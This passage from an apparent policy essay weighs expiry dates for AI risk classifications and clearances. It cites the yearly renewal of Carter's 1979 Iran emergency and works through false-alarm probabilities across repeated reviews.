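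An expiry date would stop a bad estimate from lasting for ever. A classification could lapse after a year unless a new panel renewed it, much as the FRONTIER Act would limit its suspension orders. But renewal can become routine. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors have renewed it every year. Yearly reviews also add chances for error. A safe system with a 16% chance of a false alarm at each independent review has a 58% chance of at least one in five years, the same as with five assessors. Clearances would need an expiry date too, because a model that a panel gave a 4% probability of catastrophe may become more dangerous once people build better tools for it.
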